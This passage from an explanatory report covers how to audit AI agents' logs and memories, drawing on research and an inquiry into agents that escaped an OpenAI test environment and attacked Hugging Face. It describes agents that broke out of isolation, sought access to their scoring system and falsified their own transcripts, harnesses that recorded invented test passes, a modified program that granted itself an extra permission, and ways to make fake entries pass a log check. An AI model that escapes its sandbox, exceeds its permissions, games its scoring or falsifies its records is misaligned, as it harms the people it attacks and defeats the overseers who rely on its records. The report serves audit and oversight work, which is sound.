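LEFT JOIN audit.labels AS l ON l.memory_id = r.memory_id;
```

The last column matters because 50 retrievals could involve 50 different guesses or the same guess each time. If it was the same guess, correcting that one memory would solve most of the immediate problem. The log can't show whether the model acted on what it read. To find out, the auditors would have to compare the guess with the tool calls that followed, as with the meetings scheduled in the wrong time zone.

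Jeon's companion paper gives a real example of how little we can learn from a figure for the whole store. Jeon's first three labels covered 36.1 percent of the 194,620 rows. A fourth label covered another 121,296 rows, raising the total to 98.4 percent. The system read only 32 rows in total to make two decisions about whether a repair had worked. None of the newly labelled rows was among the 32, so the fourth label had no effect on either decision.

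The 32 rows had serious problems. The system had generated all 24 values that the first decision relied on. The second decision was supposed to check 45 new rows but instead read eight others, dated about 14 months in the future, and reported success. When Jeon changed the queries to accept only real measurements, both decisions went from "pass" to "undetermined" because there were no real measurements to read.

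This was one system with two decisions, and Jeon notes that the extra labels could still be useful for other purposes. But auditors with limited time should start with the records the agent used for important actions. In the invented audit, a person would check the guesses behind the 50 retrievals before the rest of the 140.

Publishing results from both copies lets readers see what the cleaning changed:

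| Query | Sealed copy | Cleaned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | 1,000 | 860 |
| Memories that are guesses | 140 | 0 |
| Retrievals of memories in the copy | 200 | 150 |
| Sessions marked as completed | 52 | 52 |

A reader who had only the cleaned copy could conclude that the assistant never guessed. The last row stays the same because the cleaning changed only memories, but some of those 52 sessions may have depended on a guess.

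### Duties to keep and duties to delete

The law may require an operator to keep contaminated records, to delete them, or to keep some parts of a database and delete others. Three articles of the EU's AI Act concern records of high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants but probably not an assistant that arranges meetings. The table describes the articles as the EU adopted them in 2024.

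| Article | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | Not yet applicable |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, normally at least six months | Not yet applicable |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems |

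An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. Operators can check the current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

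*Article 73* has started to apply, but it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems will not apply for at least another year. It is therefore unclear whether any provider has to report an incident under it yet.

Once the duty takes effect, providers will have a deadline of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026).

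Article 73(6) of the 2024 text also requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting an agent's memories could well count as such an alteration, because the memories influence what the agent does. Querying a sealed copy leaves the system unchanged, so a provider could start with that immediately.

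Data protection law can require an organisation to delete contaminated data. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data. False memories about a person are still personal data. The article has exceptions, including for data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, but they don't cover a general wish to keep evidence for a possible future audit.

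A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a lawsuit. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to impose measures on a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and can't replace them. The harshest penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. The duty to preserve records can begin before anyone files a lawsuit, as soon as a party should expect one. For an agent like OpenClaw, the operator would have to tell staff to leave the files alone and also turn off automatic deletion.

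If a user asks for erasure during a lawsuit, the exception for legal claims covers only the data the claim requires. The operator may have to keep the memories about a disputed payment and erase unrelated ones about the same user's health. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging user data for incident investigations raises privacy concerns even when organisations replace names with codes. Limiting who can read the full copy helps, but the operator still has to erase data it has no legal reason to keep.

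The auditors should plan for erasure before they seal anything. They can set a date for deleting the copy and lock the write-once storage only until then. They can also encrypt the file before storing it. Then, if they have to erase data early, they can make the locked file unreadable by destroying every copy of the key.

Suppose a user of the invented assistant makes a valid request to erase three memories. The auditors make a new copy without them, check that no traces remain in unused space or search indexes, and seal it. They destroy the old copy and any duplicates. They keep the old manifest and add an entry to the chain of custody giving the date, the legal reason and the number of memories removed, but not their contents. If all three were guesses, a rerun would give 997 memories and 137 guesses instead of the published 1,000 and 140, and the entry would explain the difference.

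## Checking whether the records were true when written

A seal preserves false records as well as true ones, and readers may trust a false entry more because it comes from a sealed copy. This is the most serious objection to auditing from a snapshot. A stronger seal wouldn't help, because the entry was already false when the snapshot was sealed. To test the records, the auditors need evidence from a source other than the agent's own software.

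### False, missing and misattributed records

| Fault | Invented example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False content | The assistant records an email that it never sent | The mail provider's log has no such email |
| Missing content | The assistant sends an email but stores no tool call | The mail provider's log has an email that the database lacks |
| Misattributed content | A memory names a user's message as its source, but the assistant made up the content | The original message |

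Financial auditors already distinguish between whether the recorded events happened ("occurrence") and whether the records include every event ("completeness"). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* borrows this distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard.

Measures of how well a log is protected don't show whether its entries were true when written. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on a scale that runs from no protection to append-only, then hash-chained, then signed. A log full of false entries can get the top grade if its writer signed it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, therefore separates how software produced a record from how well the record is protected against changes.

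### A valid hash chain over false entries

The program that runs an agent's loop, often called a harness, usually writes the only record of what the agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 16 harnesses. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

The researchers then made one of the agents, a coding agent called aider, write false records. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of its record. In another 14, it added text the model never produced, claiming that the tests had been rerun and had all passed. The researchers also gave aider a hash chain over its record, and the chain verified on all 28 runs, which are the omissions and fabrications mentioned in the section on sealing.

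Records can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9 percent) were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they were sent with other calls and 14 because they contained an argument it didn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

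The rejected calls didn't affect any files, but they matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model tried to do. If the model had tried to delete a folder in one of them, the record wouldn't show it. The gaps affected 19 of the 28 runs, and nothing in the saved records revealed them. Of 365 unaltered records from all the agents, 33 had a gap or a wrong label that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those were SWE-agent's. In one mislabeled record, SWE-agent had stored its own timeout message as if the model had written it.

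### How often readers notice

Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful reading could reveal an altered record. In each of 115 records, they removed one entry, rewrote one or added a false one. They refined the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick the altered one. Readers then saw one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
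|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records as altered. Given the same kind of record, the models did correctly name the software fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs. An auditor could easily take that as a sign that they would also notice a false entry.

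Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether the aider records were faithful, Claude objected to the invented test claim in all 14 cases. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the claim as the agent's own report all 14 times. Missing replies were harder to detect under either wording. When asked about faithfulness, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

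### Comparing two records in both directions

An agent has to call its model and act on its computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness. A proxy, a program that passes messages between the harness and the model, saved every request and reply. A separate monitor logged the processes that started and the files that changed. Together these records form what the researchers call a ledger. They compared it with the harness's own record in four steps:

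1. Split the harness's record into units. A unit is one passage of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool result.
2. Look for each of the ledger's units in the harness's record. A unit with no match is an omission.
3. Look for each of the record's units in the ledger. A unit with no match is a fabrication or a rewrite.
4. Ignore a short list of cases in which the harness legitimately writes text of its own, such as certain error messages.

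The comparison looks for identical text, so nobody has to judge whether an entry is plausible. After it caught aider's 28 false records, the researchers tested it on altered records from aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Each agent had attempted 14 programming tasks twice. For three of the agents, the researchers set every rule in advance and then repeated the runs with GPT-5.5.

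| | DeepSeek runs, five agents | GPT-5.5 runs, three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted entries found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Rewritten entries found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Fabricated entries found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Unaltered records wrongly flagged for added or changed text | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The last column is the better evidence because the researchers fixed the rules before those runs. On the DeepSeek runs, they added some of the exceptions in step 4 after reading the records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, they would have wrongly flagged 37 records. When they later ran the other two agents with GPT-5.5, they found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms of this kind on 56 unaltered records.

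The ledger needs little more space than the harness's own record, and the proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and all involved programming, so the rates could differ for an assistant that runs for months.

### What the second record missed

The missed alterations show where a false entry could hide:

- Three fabricated entries were identical to text already in the ledger.
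- Two fabricated entries were in places the rules didn't read, a user's prompt and a type of event record.
- One rewrite changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run. The harness never sends that result back to the model, so the proxy had no copy.
- Two omissions went unnoticed, one in a SWE-agent record and one in a mini-SWE-agent record. In an earlier set of runs, most of the alterations that step 2 missed were in records that held a second copy of the altered text, which the comparison matched instead.

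The four misses in the later GPT-5.5 runs were similar. In two of them, for example, the changed word was in a file copy that opencode keeps only for display.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether a sentence was in the ledger, not how many times it appeared there. A one-line change made the check stricter by letting each ledger entry support only one entry in the record. The stricter check stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

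A harness can also falsify both what the model sees and what the record contains. In 14 runs, the researchers set up mini-SWE-agent to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the proxy's copy. But the monitor had logged the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to alter.

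This kind of comparison would not have exposed the hypothetical assistant's 140 guesses. The model did write that the user was in UTC+1, so both records would contain that guess. A ledger can show that the model made a statement, but it can't show whether the statement is correct.

### Using outside logs in the invented audit

Nobody ran a proxy beside the invented assistant, but other companies' systems may have recorded its actions. Suppose the mail provider supplies a log of delivered emails and the assistant stored each email's message ID. The auditors load the log into a second database and compare the two in both directions:

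```sql
ATTACH 'mail-log.db' AS mail;

-- Delivered, but missing from the assistant's records
SELECT d.message_id
FROM mail.deliveries AS d
LEFT JOIN main.tool_calls AS t ON t.message_id = d.message_id
WHERE t.id IS NULL;

-- Recorded as sent, but never delivered
SELECT t.id
FROM main.tool_calls AS t
LEFT JOIN mail.deliveries AS d ON d.message_id = t.message_id
WHERE t.tool = 'send_email' AND t.is_error = 0
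  AND d.message_id IS NULL;
```

The log has to identify which program sent each email, or the first query will also return emails the user wrote by hand. Matching IDs don't show that the content matches, so the auditors should also compare the recipients and the hashes of any attachments. They should check for repeated IDs, because two recorded calls could match the same delivery.

Checking records outside the assistant's computer could help with the four sessions that are marked complete but have no tool calls. If the mail log contains an email that one of those sessions was supposed to send, the action happened and the assistant's record is incomplete. If the log is complete for that period and has no such email, the completion mark is false. For a task that left no trace outside the assistant's computer, the verdict remains "unable to determine".

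Auditors can spot missing records more easily if they know what the system was supposed to record. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that a logging standard can detect a message lost in transmission without specifying which steps should produce a message. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators seal a description of what the system will record before it starts. Recorders outside the agents' control would then number the entries for each kind of event, so a missing number would reveal an omission. Investigators could also tell lost evidence from evidence the system never collected.

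Outside logs can also expose misattribution. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, and the mail system shows that it was delivered. But the firm's policy requires an approval from a separate authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no such approval, so this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour is lost, so that case remains undecided. Even with every log, nobody could establish what the user understood when confirming the first email.

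### Marking memories as the agent writes them

Outside logs may be lost by the time somebody questions a memory. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test who wrote an agent's memories when only a copy of the memory store survives. An ordinary "source" field is weak evidence then, because anyone who rewrote the memories could have rewritten the field too.

MemMark hides an identifier in small choices that the agent makes when it stores something:

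1. It asks the language model for four plausible ways to store the information and how strongly it prefers each. They might differ in wording, such as "likes oat milk" and "prefers oat milk", or in which older memory to update or link to.
2. It uses a secret key and the hidden identifier to choose one of them.
3. It saves the options, the preferences and the choice beside the memory. It also puts a hash of each choice in a Merkle tree and signs the root.

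To simplify, suppose the model assigns three options probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. MemMark gives them the numbers 0–49, 50–79 and 80–99. The identifier supplies a starting position, say 10, and the key and the context supply a shift, say 55. The sum is 65, so MemMark chooses the second option. If a sum is above 99, MemMark subtracts 100. The shift looks random to anyone without the key, so each option still comes up with about the probability the model assigned it. Someone with the key can recompute the shift and check whether the stored choice fits.

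Zhang and colleagues used a 40-bit identifier and tried to recover it under three conditions.

| What survives | Share of the identifier recovered |
|---|---|
| The complete outside log | 100% |
| Part of the outside log | 8% from a tenth of the log, 51% from half, 90% from nine-tenths |
| No outside log, only the final snapshot | 100% |

Recovery from the snapshot with the wrong key reached only 15 percent. Recovery works better from the snapshot than from a partial log because the snapshot still contains everything MemMark saved beside each memory. A version with signed records recovered nothing because it had no hidden identifier.

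Nine kinds of attack each produced one of two warnings. Edited or invented records failed the hash check, and deleted records showed up as missing. In A-MEM, one of the two memory systems tested, the strongest edits reduced average recovery to 47 percent. Marking had little effect on the agents' average score for answering questions from memory, which went from 0.2816 to 0.2804. The score rose slightly in A-MEM but fell from 0.249 to 0.235 in Graphiti, the other system.

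The method works only if the developer turns it on before the agent writes the memories, so it can't help with the invented assistant. The key must also stay secret. In the snapshot condition, the signed root and the data saved beside each memory must survive too. An attacker who removed them would destroy the proof of origin, though their absence would be suspicious. An operator who holds both the secret key and the signing key could probably produce a new set of marked memories, so the auditors would still want an outside timestamp on the signed root.

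A valid mark is evidence that a particular system wrote a memory, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it does not prove the memory is true. The check would catch a record that an intruder inserted directly into the database, but not a guess by the agent or a false claim that the agent copied from a malicious document.

### What nobody can observe afterwards

Some facts are available only while the agent is running. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, tested rules for restarting interrupted agents and kept detailed records of their experiments. For one experiment, an offline check recomputed the hashes of 392 files and verified 210 logs. The paper also describes things that saved files can't establish:

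- **The exit code of a process that has ended.** An auditor can check that the saved code agrees with the rest of the record, but can't watch the process end again.
- **The original conditions in which the model ran.** Repeating the calls requires access to the same service, which may have changed.
- **Which model answered.** The service reported a model name, and nobody independently verified what was behind it.
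- **Attempts that nobody saved.** In one experiment, the researchers kept only the generated documents that suited the test, so the files don't show how many others there were.

Exit codes exposed the false test results in mini-SWE-agent, but only because a separate monitor had logged them during the runs. The auditors of the invented assistant can confirm that its database contains an error for the calendar call in session 17, but they can't make the same call again under the same conditions. If the calendar service kept no log, the assistant's record is the only evidence of what happened.

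### Does a second record only move the trust?

If the same operator controls both records and can make them agree, the auditors have replaced their trust in the assistant's software with trust in whoever wrote the second record. According to Sardianos and colleagues, a design can't defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation. It can only make the false record disagree with one that another organisation holds.

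A second record is still useful in that situation for finding accidental errors. Nobody had falsified SWE-agent's records, but SWE-agent had discarded some calls, and the researchers found them because the proxy had kept them. This only required the two programs to fail in different ways, whereas a record copied from the agent's own log would have had the same gaps.

Detecting deliberate falsification, such as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident (described in the next section), requires a record that the suspected party can't change. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs of the first three agents, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The operator would have needed the provider's help to hide a change to any of those calls. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters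 of the calls, so the rest had no outside copy to be checked against.

Auditors need to keep the standard they compare a record with where the suspect can't change it, just as they do with a manifest's hash. In one of Zhang and Liu's tests, a modified program gave itself permission for an extra action and carried it out. The checker took its list of permitted actions from that same program, so it found no mismatch and accepted the run. When the researchers repeated the test with a list saved before the program started, the checker rejected the run. The program carried out the action both times, so the saved list allowed the checker to detect the violation but did not prevent it.

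The auditors can add a line to each finding that names who wrote the supporting records and who could have changed them. For session 17, the line would read, "Only the assistant's software recorded the failed calendar update. The operator could have changed this record before the snapshot. The auditors had no log from the calendar service."

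## Having outsiders repeat the audit

In the invented example, an outsider who doubts the audit could rerun its queries, write new ones, decide what should have been copied, or collect the data again. Each option can catch errors that the previous one misses, but requires more access and has to happen sooner.

| What the outsider does | What it can catch | What it misses | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
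| Reruns the published queries on the same copy | Typing errors, altered files, unstable queries | A query that answers the wrong question | As long as the copy exists |
| Writes new queries for the same copy | Bad definitions, problems nobody looked for | Records that are missing from the copy | As long as the copy exists |
| Chooses what the operator copies | Selective or careless collection | Changes the operator makes while copying | While the operator still has the records |
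| Collects the data in person | Omissions and changes by whoever made the first copy | Records that were false when written | Before the agent changes or deletes them |

Rerunning the published query would still give 140 memories without a source, even if the assistant had wrongly attached a user's message to some of its guesses. An outsider could find those guesses by comparing each memory with the message it cites.

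If the auditors had copied only the main database file, no query could recover the 35 memories in the log. An outsider who chose the files would have asked for the log too. If the operator had removed records while making the copy, the outsider would have to make a new copy. Even the new copy would contain any false records the assistant had written. Exposing false records requires a recorder outside the agent's software, as in the experiment by Dai and colleagues.

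### Matching hashes and totals

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested ways to stop a coding agent from leaking secrets or changing protected files. They ran 30 tasks twice under each of five security set-ups, for 300 runs. They couldn't tell from the saved records which version of their code had been running, so they froze the code and repeated all 300 runs.

An audit of the second round looks thorough. All 75 frozen files matched their recorded hashes, and all 63 successful web requests matched the receipts saved by the receiving service. Attacks caused harm in 12, 6, 0, 4 and 1 of 36 runs under the five set-ups, the same totals as in the first round.

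Singh and Srinivasa still don't call this an independent replication. The same team had run the same tasks on the same model, at a setting that allows little randomness, so similar totals were likely even if the tasks or the scoring were faulty. It's also impossible to tell from the second round which code ran in the first. The audit couldn't recheck task success in 60 of the 300 runs because nobody had saved the files the check needed. In a third round, the last total was 2 instead of 1.

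Another of their experiments shows that a count from a verified dataset can be wrong. All 42 frozen files matched their hashes, and the original check found encoded secrets in five messages from the attack runs. A broader check of the messages from those runs found secrets in three more, which rerunning the original check would have missed every time.

Outsiders can't yet check the audit's raw evidence because it isn't public. The summaries Singh and Srinivasa have prepared would let a reader recalculate the tables, but not confirm that a secret reached the receiving service.

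### An inquiry inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. Agents running those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

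OpenAI set 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed was from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI had asked them to include the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

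The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't search the company's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to supply. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

### How the dataset grew

| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
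| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method that favours what the company already knows about. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them.

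The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI initially chose to go ahead without it, saying the data would take substantial extra time to assemble. After the investigators' second draft reported the low coverage, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. A simple search had selected transcripts that showed any sign that an agent had used the board, whatever it did there.

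The investigators then traced another 100 messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the probable author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity, although many transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent did. By a standard calculation, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between 86 and 97 percent.

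The wider dataset changed the investigators' findings. They had thought a name on the board referred to a project phase, but learned that it belonged to an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. On the third visit, they also learned that agents had falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts. New queries on the first 285 transcripts could not have made up for the missing ones.

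The messages came from a copy of the main board that OpenAI made on 20 July. The copy had about 1.2 million entries but only a little over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split many files into hundreds or thousands of entries each. By the end of 13 July, agents had obtained administrator credentials for the system that held the board, so they could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out.

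The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test covered stretches with many known times, so estimates elsewhere are probably less accurate.

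### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but for some searches they didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

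The investigators describe the agents as "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack, so the investigators were relying on one of the models they were investigating. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they say they could have missed one.

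The alternative was to leave most of the material unread. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's team on the same difficulty, saying that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Having a model from another developer repeat some of the searches would have been a useful safeguard. If confidentiality was a concern, the investigators could have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's computers.

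### What a reader can recheck

The inquiry followed some of the steps set out in earlier sections and not others.

| Step | What the investigators report |
|---|---|
| Fixing the data | OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July and supplied the transcripts in three batches |
| Sealing it | They mention no hashes or outside timestamps for either dataset |
| Fixing the questions | They agreed on seven questions before the first visit, but wrote most of their searches after seeing data |
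| Publishing the queries | They give the text patterns that sorted the messages, and outline the AI searches |
| Publishing the data | They quote some messages and up to 30 extracts of the agents' reasoning, and paraphrase other extracts |
| Reporting gaps | They list missing data, mistakes and untested assumptions in detail |

Readers can't rerun the searches, but they can check some of the arithmetic. The seven categories of board entries add up to the stated total of 1,200,597. The results of tracing 100 messages add up to 101, because the detailed breakdown lists seven messages with only a probable author, while the text gives six. The investigators probably counted one message twice.

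A second discrepancy, which is harder to resolve, is in the number of messages that weren't files. The text gives about 63,000, but the five categories add up to 70,288 for the week of the attack. Leaving out automated logs and coordination messages gives 63,363, so the text may use a narrower definition. Neither discrepancy affects the main conclusions, but a reader with the data could settle both in minutes.

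OpenAI had good reasons not to publish the transcripts, which contain working attack techniques and details of its systems. It could still have hashed both datasets when it handed them over, and the investigators could have published the manifest's hash in their report without revealing the contents. A court or regulator that later obtained the files could then check that they were the ones the investigators used.

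### The two companies' accounts

Hugging Face collected its own record of the attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report put the total at 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The company used AI agents to analyse its evidence. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers because commercial models refused to process the attack commands.

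From this log, Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems but not their reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues could read in OpenAI's transcripts. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the later report, inferred from the log that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because it sent every destructive cloud command in a test mode that changes nothing. Wijk and colleagues' analysis agents looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as seeking information about how OpenAI's test was scored, or access to the scoring system. The investigators had no time to check those classifications closely.

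The best independent evidence in the case came from comparing the two companies' records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Neither company had written the other's records, so a mistake in one log is very unlikely to have produced the match.

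OpenAI says it preserved the storage of a compromised server on 5 July and files from the outside account on 20 July. It also wiped and reinstalled machines it knew the agents had compromised. This was a sensible way to remove intruders, but OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether anyone copied the disks first, which an auditor would want to know.

Agreement between the published reports is weaker evidence than agreement between the logs, because the reports share sources. If all the reports give the same date for an event, they may all have got it from one log. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI drew on the Wijk team's investigation for its own report. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company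 CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's later report includes code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost entirely text with a table of events. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, so readers know that the agents were allowed to use only one specified weakness in each task, but can't judge the wording.

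### Objections to the terms

OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data. Apart from a general description of the scope and terms, it could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, not just personal details or security secrets. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The limits on dates and questions matter more than the redactions, because they excluded whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. OpenAI reports that one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but the outside investigators had no mandate to examine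 it. Their terms also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's investigation.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where their report notes it.

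The inquiry's history supports part of this defence. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the last visit gave them evidence that made the agents' behaviour look worse. A stricter demand at the start might have prevented any outside inquiry. But readers have to take the statement about redactions on trust, and it comes from people who say they were thinking about future access while they negotiated the text.

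Some changes would have made the inquiry easier to trust without exposing OpenAI's secrets. The investigators could have chosen the dates and written the search that selected the transcripts. OpenAI could have limited its redactions to categories agreed in advance, such as credentials and unpatched security flaws. An outside body could also have kept a sealed copy of the data and the unredacted report, so that a later investigator could check the findings and the redactions.
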